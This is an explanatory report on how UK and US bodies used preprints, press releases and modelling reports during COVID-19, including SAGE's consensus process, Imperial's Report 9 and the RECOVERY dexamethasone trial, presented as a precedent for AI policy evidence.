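# Government use of unreviewed preprints during COVID-19 as a precedent for AI policy

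## Preprints, peer review and the bodies that advised governments

Between 2020 and 2022, governments based many of their decisions about COVID-19 on research that no journal had yet reviewed. This research reached them as papers posted online, unpublished analyses from universities and health agencies, and press releases from drug companies. Some of the decisions turned out well and others badly. In June 2020 the United Kingdom adopted the steroid dexamethasone for seriously ill hospital patients on the day the trial's investigators announced their result, which later held up. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020 on little evidence, and revoked the authorization in June.

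Governments now have to make policy on artificial intelligence from similar evidence. Researchers post most of the findings without review, and AI developers publish many of the rest about their own products. How much governments can learn from the pandemic depends on what made some unreviewed findings safe to act on, and on whether anything similar exists for AI. Peer review is only a rough guide to reliability, because a regulator may have rigorously checked a result that no journal has reviewed, and a paper in a leading journal may rest on data that nobody can verify.

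### Preprints and their screening

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before journal peer review. Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, specify that the manuscript is complete. This matters to a government because a complete paper sets out methods and results that an outsider can examine, whereas a press release may give little more than a headline figure. The wider term "unreviewed evidence" covers preprints, press releases, institutional reports and unpublished analyses.

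Physicists have used the preprint server arXiv since 1991, but bioRxiv, for biology, opened only in 2013, and medRxiv, for health research, in June 2019, about half a year before the outbreak. Levchenko and colleagues estimated that preprints made up under 1% of life-science papers in 2016 and 10.7% in 2023. Most officials and health reporters who turned to medRxiv in early 2020 probably had little practice reading it.

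Both servers screen papers before posting them. medRxiv (2022) describes two steps. Staff first check that the manuscript is research, not commentary, that an ethics body approved or exempted the study, that the text could not identify a patient, and that any clinical trial has a registration number. Software checks for plagiarism. A volunteer clinician or other health professional then considers whether the paper reports health research and whether posting it could harm the public. Doubtful cases go to senior staff, and sometimes to the founders or outside advisers. Screening usually takes two to four days. bioRxiv (2022) uses a similar procedure, with heads of research laboratories as the volunteers, and usually finishes in 24 to 48 hours. About 5% of bioRxiv submissions do not meet its criteria.

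Nobody in this process is responsible for judging whether the finding is right. When medRxiv launched, MDedge's *Preprints come to medicine* reported that the server's screeners would not scrutinize study design or the strength of the science, and medRxiv says it does not endorse a paper's methods, assumptions or conclusions. The check for public harm considers what might happen if people believed the paper, so a poor study can pass if its message looks harmless. medRxiv's guidance to authors treats work as potentially dangerous if it could compromise accepted public health measures on transmission, immunization or therapy, so a sound study that contradicts official advice may have to wait for a journal.

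An early failure shows how little the screening guarantees. On 31 January 2020 bioRxiv posted a paper claiming an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new coronavirus and HIV. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the bioRxiv paper's authors withdrew it within three days under heavy public criticism, but that it still became the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint of the first ten months of 2020. Open posting exposed the error quickly but did much less to stop the claim from spreading. A withdrawn paper may also stay online; medRxiv, for instance, keeps the original accessible with a "Withdrawn" watermark.

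### What peer review catches

In peer review, a journal's editors ask outside specialists to look for weaknesses in a paper's assumptions, methods and conclusions. The editors typically publish the paper only once they think the authors have dealt with the objections. Fraser and colleagues put the usual time from submission to acceptance in the life sciences at about six months, longer than the whole first wave of the pandemic in most of Europe.

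Specialist reviewers can spot an unsuitable comparison group, a missing analysis or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, but they mostly cannot check the data. Ravinetto, Caillet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preprints in times of COVID19* that journals have no systematic way to give reviewers the original data or the analysis code. Reviewers therefore have roughly the same information as any careful reader, and must trust that the patients existed and were counted correctly.

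In 2020, The Lancet published a study reporting that hydroxychloroquine harmed COVID-19 patients, then retracted it within weeks. *Pandemic scientific data sharing recommendations* (Doron and Branch-Elliman, 2023) cites the affair as a failure of peer review, since nobody could verify the data, which came from a company called Surgisphere. The Economist's *Scientific research on the coronavirus is being released in a torrent* traced part of the enthusiasm for the same drug to a French study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, whose rigor other scientists soon questioned.

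Ravinetto and colleagues still think review is worth waiting for. They argue that the word "preprint" misleads politicians and journalists because it suggests that printing will follow, and they prefer "unrefereed manuscript". They also argue that trial findings available only as preprints should never be the sole basis for introducing a treatment. In June 2020, that rule would have kept dexamethasone from dying patients until a journal published the trial. Their stronger point is that people remember the first figure they hear and rarely replace it after a correction.

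### How far preprints spread in 2020

Researchers posted few preprints during earlier epidemics. Fraser and colleagues counted 78 on bioRxiv about Zika during the epidemic of 2015 to 2016, and 10 about Ebola during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. In the first ten months of 2020, bioRxiv and medRxiv together posted 10,232 about COVID-19. The 2020 total includes medRxiv, which did not exist during the earlier epidemics, but bioRxiv alone posted more than 2,300.

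Across all servers, preprints made up about 35% of the COVID-19 literature at the end of April 2020, or 6,710 of some 19,000 papers. By the end of October, the literature had grown to more than 125,000 papers and the preprint share had fallen to about 25%, as journals caught up. Some papers are counted twice, once as a preprint and once as an article. The decline is consistent with preprints mattering most at the start of a crisis, when officials have the least other evidence.

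At the start of 2020, COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv drew abstract views at 18 times the rate of other preprints and downloads at 27 times the rate. News outlets covered 28.7% of them at least once, compared with 1.0% of other preprints. 85% of the corresponding authors on COVID-19 preprints were posting to these servers for the first time.

Fraser and colleagues also searched the reference lists of 81 COVID-19 policy documents from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and the World Health Organization's scientific briefs. Fifty-two of the documents cited at least one preprint, and the full set contained 255 preprint citations, about three per document. They found 16 preprint citations in 38 documents on other subjects from the same sources, dating back to September 2018, or fewer than one for every two documents.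 The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because some of the 38 documents date from 2020 and medRxiv did not launch until mid-2019. Even in the COVID-19 documents that cited preprints, they typically made up less than a fifth of the references.

Reference lists are also a weak guide to decisions. All three sources only brief or advise, and a citation count cannot distinguish a preprint that changed a policy from one that an author added for completeness. Finding out what influenced a government's decisions requires tracing particular findings through the bodies that handled them.

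### Who advised and who decided

In the United Kingdom, the central advisory body was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis. SAGE says on its *About us* page that its advice is a consensus view limited to scientific matters, and that it does not make decisions or set policy. Ministers make the decisions, and they also weigh economic and social considerations. On much of public health, UK ministers decide only for England, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments.

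Groups below SAGE did much of the detailed work. The *SAGE explainer* (2020), which the government issued that May, names two main subgroups for COVID-19: SPI-M, with 40 to 45 participants, for modelling, and SPI-B, with 18, for behavioral science. SPI-M existed before the pandemic as a standing group of the health department. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, SPI-M became a formal subgroup of SAGE and issued regular consensus statements on the spread of the virus and the effect of restrictions. NERVTAG, the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group, is also a standing group. By its own account (NERVTAG, 2023), it was founded in 2014 and first met about the outbreak on 13 January 2020, before SAGE had convened. It went on to meet about 75 times, often weekly, and reported to both the health department and SAGE.

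Decisions about vaccines and medicines went through other bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a product may be used in the UK. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises ministers on who should receive a vaccine, in what order and at what interval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and vaccines may go on the market. In an emergency, it can issue an emergency use authorization, which is temporary and requires less evidence than full approval. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes guidance on topics such as masks, isolation and vaccination, but state and local governments hold most of the power to make it binding. Each agency has a committee of outside vaccine experts, VRBPAC at the FDA and ACIP at the CDC, but does not have to follow its votes.

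Doron and Branch-Elliman recount that both committees saw a May 2022 preprint that ranked COVID-19 as the fourth leading cause of death among Americans under 19. A revised version ranked it seventh, and the journal article ranked it eighth. The estimated death rate fell from 7.2 per 100,000 in the first version to 1.0 in the last.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises its member states but cannot compel them. Its guidance was still very influential, especially in countries without large scientific agencies.

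Of the bodies discussed here, only regulators such as the FDA and the MHRA can require a company to hand over patient-level data (the record of each trial participant) and reject its product if it refuses. SAGE, the WHO and journal reviewers have no such power over the researchers whose papers they read.

### Kinds of evidence and how to read them

The most trustworthy evidence on a treatment usually comes from a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to the treatment or a comparison group. The groups then differ only by chance and by treatment. A platform trial is a randomized trial that tests several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them as results arrive. "Clinical trial" is a broader term, which medRxiv applies to any study that assigns people to an intervention, with or without a comparison group.

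An observational study compares groups that nobody assigned at random. If doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, those patients will do better whether or not the drug works. Statisticians can adjust only for recorded factors, such as age. medRxiv therefore asks authors to avoid causal language, particularly in studies that look back at existing records, and may decline papers that ignore the advice.

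A model computes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as how many people each infected person infects. Its output can be no better than those assumptions, but there may be no other way to project an outbreak's course early on. Surveillance data are the routine counts of cases, hospital admissions, deaths and sequenced virus samples. They are available quickly, but they change when the amount of testing changes. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Pooling reduces random error but does not correct a flaw that the studies share, and one large fraudulent trial can determine the result.

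Trials often report a risk ratio with a confidence interval. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to usual care. If 80 patients die in the drug group and 100 in the usual-care group, the risks of death are 8% and 10%. The risk ratio is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80, which means the risk of death was 20% lower in the drug group. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean more deaths on the drug.

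Chance alone might produce a gap of 20 deaths, and the confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the ratio. Researchers usually calculate it by taking the logarithm of the ratio and finding its standard error, here √(1/80 − 1/1,000 + 1/100 − 1/1,000), or about 0.143. They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to ratios, which gives a 95% interval of 0.60 to 1.06. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. Because this interval includes 1, the trial is consistent with either a large benefit or a slight harm. With five times as many patients and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to 0.71 to 0.91, and a health minister could be fairly confident that the drug saves lives.

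A ratio does not show the starting risk. In this example, 0.80 means two fewer deaths per 100 patients, but among people whose starting risk of dying was 0.1%, it means only two fewer per 10,000. The interval accounts only for chance, so an observational study of 100,000 patients can produce a very narrow interval around a wrong number.

### The AI counterparts

The closest counterpart to a medRxiv preprint is an arXiv paper. Physicists started the arXiv server, and AI researchers now use it heavily. Its screening is lighter than medRxiv's. In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv describes quick checks that a submission fits its subject area and would interest professional researchers. If the submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up.

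The server has recently tightened its rules, but not for new experimental results. Singh (2025) reports that since 31 October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. An essay on how to regulate AI therefore needs review before it appears there, while a paper claiming to have measured a dangerous ability does not. CERN Courier (2026) adds that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as citations to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. This penalty addresses carelessness but does not test whether a paper's results are correct.

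A system card is an AI developer's report on its own tests of a model's abilities, behavior and risks. The developer chooses the tests and publishes the card itself, without screening by a preprint server or review by a journal. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes or nonprofit laboratories, test the model themselves and report the results, often with access that the developer agreed to give.

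## How SAGE and the CDC took in unreviewed evidence

SAGE could not demand a research team's data or wait for journal review. Its main safeguard was to have several teams work on the same question and compare their answers. The CDC, a large agency with its own scientists, relied more on its staff to select outside papers and clear the agency's own papers.

### From a research team to a minister

In autumn 2020, university researchers who sat on SPI-M-O, the operational version of the modelling group SPI-M, could take a new estimate of how fast infections were growing in England straight to the group's next meeting. Hallett (2025), who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, writes in its second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that SPI-M-O's modellers did much of their work without being asked. Officials commissioned the rest, at first through the secretariat of the government's emergency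 committee and from May 2020 through a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office.

At the meeting, the modellers compared and challenged results from several institutions, including Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the universities of Warwick and Exeter. They then agreed a consensus statement for SAGE. In one respect this was a harder test than journal review, because rival teams could work on the same question with their own code rather than just read a paper. A wide gap between their answers would show that at least one model needed explaining.

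Agreement between the teams was weaker evidence because they often shared data and assumptions. Most models assumed people's behavior would stay constant unless a government intervened, but people changed their habits, often unpredictably. The group was also fairly narrow. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller who took part, told the inquiry that the Imperial and London School teams dominated it and that the advice was less robust as a result.

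SAGE considered the modellers' statement alongside papers from its other groups. Evidence on treatments went separately through an appraisal group called RAPID C-19. After each meeting, SAGE's secretariat drafted minutes, and its co-chairs signed them off. The co-chairs were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. The minutes went to government departments as SAGE's official written advice, and Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister in person.

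The minutes gave a single agreed view. A review of the 2009 swine flu response had recommended this, so that ministers would not have to choose between experts. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus delayed the advice by two days at most. But the written record left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, thought that presenting several opinions would be worse, because a prime minister would ask which expert to believe and end up acting on one person's view. Hallett largely sided with Van-Tam.

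Some minutes also included a confidence rating, such as high or low, for a statement, as NERVTAG did in its assessments of new variants. A rating lets advisers pass on an early finding without overselling it, which is useful when most of the evidence is unreviewed. SAGE used ratings only occasionally, and Whitty told the inquiry that it should have used them more thoroughly from the beginning. Without a rating, a minister reading the minutes could not easily tell a well-supported estimate from an early guess.

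The UK Government began publishing SAGE's advice on 29 May 2020 and had released 684 papers and minutes by the end of April 2021, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. The response described the papers as "pre-print publications" that had provided rapid evidence and had not been peer reviewed. This was a loose use of the term, because many of the papers were short notes written for a particular meeting, and in the first months outsiders could read them only after ministers had acted.

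### What one modelling team supplied

Very little of this evidence passed through a preprint server, at least for Imperial's COVID-19 Response Team. In *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*, van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues (2024) counted all 620 items the team put out between January 2020 and February 2022. They searched the government's published collection of scientific evidence for items that had been available to, or considered by, SAGE or the government's chief scientific and medical advisers. They found 130: 128 reports, two preprints and no journal articles.

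They also searched a database of policy documents from around the world. Here journal articles did best:

| Type of output | Number | Available to or considered by UK advisers | Cited in policy documents worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 128 | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Preprints | 97 | 2 | 38 of 97 (39%) |
| Journal articles | 231 | 0 | 141 of 231 (61%) |
| News items | 112 | 0 | 18 of 112 (16%) |

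The last column leaves out the 116 reports that the UK government itself released, including 35 it had commissioned from the team and 19 consensus statements that drew on the team's models along with others. On average, policy documents cited an item 256 days after its release. Officials writing months later could cite the journal version, but SAGE had only the report when it met the week the report came out.

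The count of zero journal articles covers only what the government listed as evidence, so SAGE's members may still have consulted journals. Of the 51 reports that the team published itself, 33 were later reviewed and published in a journal. Reports and preprints together took an average of 202 days to appear in a journal, long after most of the decisions they bore on had been made.

Most of the seven authors work at the Imperial center that housed the response team, and one of them, Neil Ferguson, led that team. They say the publication rate shows the team's scientific rigor, but they were poorly placed to judge that. Their counts are less open to bias because they come largely from public collections. They concede that their method cannot distinguish a paper that changed a decision from one that ministers used to justify a decision they had already made.

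### Imperial's Report 9

The team's best-known report shows how fast this route could work and what it left unchecked. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson and his colleagues posted their ninth COVID-19 report on Imperial's website. They had adapted a pandemic influenza simulation that Ferguson had written more than 13 years earlier, in which people infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Working from early, patchy data, they assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average at the start of an uncontrolled epidemic, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

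The team calculated that if nobody did anything to slow the virus, 81% of people would catch it, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The team then modelled mitigation, which meant isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others. Mitigation would halve the deaths, but around 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain, and demand for intensive care would be at least eight times what hospitals could supply. Only suppression would keep hospitals within capacity, which meant cutting contact across the whole population until each case led to fewer than one other on average. The team warned that governments might have to keep this up until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more later.

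The headline figure depended very little on the simulation, because a much simpler model with the same two assumptions gives nearly the same number. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes at random, the share of people who are eventually infected, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−2.4*z*), which gives about 88%. For Great Britain's population of roughly 65 million, that means 57 million infections and, at a fatality rate of 0.9%, about 515,000 deaths. The comparison between mitigation and suppression did depend on how the simulation represented households, schools and workplaces.

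The report's influence on the UK government is easy to overstate. The government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day it came out, but the team had already been sharing results with officials, and the report says the modelling had informed policy in recent weeks. There was also other evidence. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that true case numbers were several times higher than earlier estimates and that slowing the spread would not be enough to protect hospitals. SPI-M-O, which drew on several teams, also agreed on 16 March that measures like those in the mitigation scenario were very unlikely to keep intensive care from being overwhelmed. Scottish officials had less evidence to compare, and at first they scaled Imperial's UK-wide model down to the Scottish population, an approach their chief statistician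 later called good enough for decisions on the first lockdown.

The White House issued national guidelines on social distancing the same day. Deborah Birx, who coordinated its coronavirus response, told reporters that new modelling from groups in the United Kingdom had informed the advice.

Outside scientists and programmers soon objected that they could not inspect the code. Ferguson acknowledged that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code written in C. In late April the team released a version that software engineers had helped tidy up, and critics then complained that it could give different results from the same inputs. At the end of May, Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who runs a scheme for checking research code, reran the analysis and reproduced the report's results with only small differences. His check showed that the published numbers came from the code,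 but it did not test whether 2.4 and 0.9% were the right inputs, and it came more than two months after the decisions.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario, an estimate of what would happen if people and governments did not change their behaviour. They did change it, so the figure cannot be checked against events, and critics who later called it a failed forecast misread it. Hallett found that ministers confused scenarios with forecasts throughout the pandemic. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to argue publicly for a second lockdown, and newspapers then attacked the modellers when deaths stayed below the "predictions".

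### The CDC's two channels

CDC staff, by contrast, had to find the few useful papers among thousands. From April 2020 the agency compiled a COVID-19 Science Update, a digest of new research that it made public that September. According to *Publication and Impact of Preprints Included in the First 100 Editions* (Otridge, Ogden and colleagues, 2022), the CDC's library worked with the WHO to search every day for all new COVID-19 papers and remove duplicates. A team inside the agency's COVID-19 response then picked out papers on its priority topics and summarized them.

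The first 100 editions, which ran to July 2021, covered 1,971 papers, of which 275 (14%) were preprints. Preprints made up 6% of the papers in the 2020 editions and about 27% in the 2021 editions. Their share of the wider literature had fallen during 2020, so the CDC's staff seem to have become more willing to use preprints, or to have found more that they needed.

By August 2021, journals had published 152 of the 275 preprints, or 55.3%. Among those that had been online for longer than the median time to publication, 2.3 months, the share was 67.8%. Otridge and colleagues, all of them CDC employees, contrast this with rates of between 5% and 21% in earlier studies of COVID-19 preprints and conclude that the selection worked well. The comparison makes the CDC's selection look somewhat better than it was. One earlier study, by Fraser and colleagues, covered only the first ten months of 2020,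 so many of its preprints had little time to reach a journal. Publication is also an indirect test, since a journal may accept a paper after its main estimate has changed. The selectors probably did choose better than average, but their job ended when a paper entered the digest, and US guidance sometimes went uncorrected after a preprint's figures changed.

The CDC published most of its own findings in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR). Senior scientists at several levels of the agency clear each article, and the MMWR's editors then examine it closely, but most articles do not go to outside reviewers as they would at a journal. This process can be demanding, and it is far quicker than a journal's. But the reviewers work for the agency whose policies the findings may support or cast doubt on, and part of their job is to make sure each article fits CDC policy. In September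 2020, Politico reported that political appointees at the health department had also tried to change MMWR reports that they thought undermined the president's message.

### What policy documents cited

Early evidence on citations, however, seems to show that policy documents relied more on journals than on preprints. For *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2020) collected 37,725 policy documents issued in 114 countries between January and late May 2020, of which 7,730 concerned COVID-19, and matched their references to databases of scientific papers. Of the papers cited in the COVID-19 documents, 19.9% dated from 2020, more than ten times the share in other policy documents. Preprint servers had posted far more COVID-19 papers than journals had published, but they drew fewer policy citations than average. The documents heavily cited respected medical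 journals such as The Lancet.

Gao and colleagues, whose own paper was a preprint, concluded that peer-reviewed journals remained an important source of evidence for policy. That is a fair reading of the reference lists, and it fits what Fraser and colleagues found in a much smaller set of documents. Gao's study also found that coronavirus papers cited in policy documents had an average of 68 citations from other scientists, compared with fewer than two for coronavirus papers not cited there. Policy writers apparently chose papers that scientists rated highly, although government attention may have led to some of the citations.

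None of this shows that decisions waited for peer review. The collection included documents from think tanks and international organizations as well as governments, and many were written to explain or discuss a policy. An unpublished estimate that a minister heard in a briefing would not appear in it, and databases of scientific papers can easily miss a report that a university has posted on its own website. Imperial's record suggests how the government could have used unreviewed reports when it made decisions, even though later documents cited journal articles.

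### The inquiry's verdict and the government's reply

Hallett concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. She criticised the four UK governments much more harshly, summing up their response as "too little, too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling which suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. That estimate also comes from a scenario, so it is uncertain. Even so, by her account, the serious mistake in March 2020 was delay, and it was right to act on unreviewed modelling.

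Part of the delay arose because ministers did not tell their advisers clearly what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it would consider. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M-O, said that the group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether they were politically acceptable. Ministers also gave advisers little feedback. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioral science group, said its advice often seemed to vanish into a "black hole". Without feedback, advisers could not correct ministers' misreadings of their findings. Vallance wrote in his private notes in June 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

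For future emergencies, Hallett wanted minutes to state the group's level of confidence and explain the causes of any uncertainty. She also formally recommended that the government keep a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, and routinely publish technical advice and minutes as soon as possible.

The UK Government (2026) replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with her recommendations. It said it already had an expert register and would spend 2026 improving how it selects people, but it treated open calls as a longer-term ambition. It cited 2024 guidance that SAGE papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate", and added that releasing advice could sometimes be harmful. Future ministers can therefore still withhold the evidence behind a decision at the time when outside scientists could find a mistake in it. The formal recommendations on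 scientific advice did not include confidence ratings, and the government said only that it had passed the report's other findings to its policy teams to consider.

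## Dexamethasone: a large trial adopted on the day of its announcement

On 16 June 2020, the University of Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, prevented about a third of deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators. The same day, the National Health Service (NHS) sent hospitals an alert about using it. The investigators had not yet posted a preprint, so the only public evidence was a press release. SAGE played almost no part in this. The finding held up, largely because of how the investigators had set up their trial three months earlier.

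### How RECOVERY was built

RECOVERY stands for Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy. Peter Horby, an Oxford specialist in infectious diseases who also chaired NERVTAG, led the trial with his colleague Martin Landray. Horby (2024) recounts in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* that on 21 February 2020 NERVTAG strongly recommended testing unproven treatments only within clinical trials. He had already applied for funding to run a trial in China. By early March the epidemic there was under control, and the funders asked him to consider moving the trial to the UK or the European Union. The chief medical officer endorsed the new plan on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March.

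Expert opinion would have been a poor guide to which drug would work. On 9 March, a NERVTAG subgroup that Horby chaired ranked the antiviral remdesivir first and steroids fourth among candidates for a trial in hospital patients. Many treatment guidelines at the time advised against steroids. RECOVERY eventually tested 16 treatments for COVID-19, and only four reduced deaths.

The investigators kept the procedure simple so that overstretched wards could take part. Staff entered a consenting patient's basic details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to usual care plus a drug. Twice as many patients were assigned to usual care as to dexamethasone. The comparison excluded patients whose doctors thought they definitely needed the drug or definitely should not have it. Staff filled in one follow-up form when the patient died, left hospital or reached 28 days. The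 investigators took much of the remaining information from NHS records and death registers.

Recruitment also had official backing. Arthur (2024) writes on behalf of NHS England in *First Witness Statement of Gareth Arthur* that the UK's four chief medical officers and NHS England's medical director named RECOVERY one of three national priority trials. The trial recruited in 176 NHS organizations and enrolled about 15% of all COVID-19 patients in UK hospitals.

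The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Doctors and patients knew who was taking dexamethasone, which could have biased judgments about whether someone felt better, but deaths are hard to misjudge. About 8% of the usual-care group also received dexamethasone, which would tend to make the drug look slightly less effective than it was.

A steering committee decided when to stop recruiting, without seeing how the groups compared. This prevented it from stopping at a favorable moment and mistaking a lucky run for a real effect. The committee calculated that if 20% of patients died on usual care, 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 16% on the drug. It closed recruitment on 8 June, once the drug group had passed 2,000. An independent, seven-person data monitoring committee watched the results as they accumulated.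 According to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*, the plan was to publish interim results if that committee found strong evidence on deaths.

### From press release to journal

The team compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. The University of Oxford's press release, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), gave results for three groups of patients, grouped by how much help they needed with breathing. The preprint, *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2020), followed on 22 June. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the reviewed version (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2020) on 17 July.

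| | Press release, 16 June | Preprint, 22 June | Journal, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days after announcement | 0 | 6 | 31 |
| Deaths on dexamethasone | Not given | 454 (21.6%) | 482 (22.9%) |
| Deaths on usual care | Not given | 1,065 (24.6%) | 1,110 (25.7%) |
| Rate ratio, all patients | Not given | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92) | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| On a ventilator | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.88) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.82) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
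| Oxygen only | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| No oxygen | 1.22 (0.86 to 1.75) | 1.22 (0.93 to 1.61) | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.55) |

A rate ratio compares how fast patients died in each group over the 28 days, and can be read much like a risk ratio. The ratios barely changed between the announcement and the journal publication, although the journal version included 73 more deaths than the preprint. When the team analyzed the data for the preprint, 4.8% of patients had not yet completed 28 days, and it assumed that those who had already gone home would survive. By July, that share had fallen to 0.1%.

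The press release mislabelled its 99% confidence intervals as 95% intervals. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service repeated the figures with the wrong label in *UK-led clinical trial RECOVERY shows steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients*, and the preprint corrected it six days after the release. A careful statistician could have spotted the mistake from the release alone, because it gave a p-value of 0.0003 for ventilated patients, whereas a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.88 would imply a p-value of about 0.005. The mistake was harmless because 99% intervals are wider than 95% intervals, so the wrong label made the result look less certain than it was.

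More importantly, the press release did not mention that the team had adjusted the ratios for age, which was not in the first version of its analysis plan. The team made the adjustment because the patients on dexamethasone were, by chance, 1.1 years older on average, and older patients were more likely to die. A late change to an analysis plan deserves suspicion, because researchers could choose whichever method favors their drug. Without the adjustment, dividing 22.9% by 25.7% gives a risk ratio of 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.98, which is still a reduction in deaths but a smaller and less certain one. Adjusting was reasonable given how strongly age affects survival, and the preprint disclosed the change and reported both sets of results.

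Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died on dexamethasone and 14.0% on usual care. That gap could be chance, or the drug could have harmed them. There is a plausible reason for the difference between groups. White (2024), in *Expert report on the development and trials of new and repurposed therapeutics*, explains that the virus multiplies first, and that dangerous lung inflammation usually follows about a week after symptoms start, with low blood oxygen usually its first clinical sign. A drug that calms the immune system helps at that stage, but earlier it may hinder the body's fight against the virus. The investigators had also planned in advance to compare these groups, so they did not find the pattern by searching through the results.

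### How many patients to treat to prevent one death

To estimate how many lives a drug will save, doctors use the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the difference in the risk of death. *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* lists the deaths behind the journal's percentages:

- **On a ventilator:** 95 of 324 patients died on dexamethasone (29.3%) and 283 of 683 on usual care (41.4%). The difference is 12.1 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.121 is about 8.
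- **Oxygen only:** 298 of 1,279 died on dexamethasone (23.3%) and 682 of 2,604 on usual care (26.2%). The difference is 2.9 points, and 1 ÷ 0.029 is about 35.

The press release instead said that treating about 8 ventilated patients, or about 25 on oxygen, would prevent one death. The age adjustment accounts for most of the gap between 25 and 35. If *r* is the risk of death on usual care and *h* is the rate ratio, the risk on the drug is roughly 1 − (1 − *r*)^*h*. For patients on oxygen, that is 1 − (1 − 0.262)^0.82, or about 22.0%. This is 4.2 points lower than on usual care, so doctors would need to treat about 24 patients to prevent one death. The same calculation for ventilated patients still gives about 8. Even treating 35 patients to prevent one death would be a very good result for a cheap drug taken for at most ten days.

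### What stood in for journal review

Much of the checking happened before there were any results. An ethics committee and the MHRA approved the trial, and the team published its protocol and analysis plan on its website. The two committees then guarded against stopping the trial when the results happened to look favorable. A journal reviewer who sees only a finished paper can do little to prevent this, so in this respect RECOVERY had better protection than many published studies.

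The final analysis had less outside scrutiny. The trial team held the full database and did the calculations itself. There is no sign that a regulator or independent statistician repeated them before 16 June. Journal reviewers would probably not have repeated them either, but they might have caught the mislabelled intervals and asked about the age adjustment. The MHRA inspected the trial in March 2021, nine months after the NHS adopted the drug. Horby complained that the inspectors had applied the rules too rigidly and burdened a busy team.

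While running the trial, Horby also advised the government through NERVTAG and attended most SAGE meetings, and he had agreed the plan with the chief medical officer in person. These links probably sped up both the trial and the decision. They also meant that officials were relying on someone they knew well, which is a good reason for the separate monitoring committee.

Later meta-analyses also found fewer deaths with steroids, but little of their evidence was independent of RECOVERY. *Dexamethasone for treating SARS-CoV-2 infection* pooled two randomized trials and found a risk ratio of 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97), but 6,425 of its 6,724 patients came from RECOVERY. *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents* cites a meta-analysis of seven randomized steroid trials that found fewer deaths among critically ill patients. Three of those trials, including RECOVERY, used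 dexamethasone.

### The case against acting on a press release

Some doctors objected in June 2020 that they could not judge the result without the data. The complaint was fair, because The Lancet had retracted the Surgisphere paper earlier that month. The press release gave the dose, the size of the groups and the main ratios. It omitted the number of deaths in each group and the number of patients who had yet to complete 28 days, so doctors abroad had to trust the investigators.

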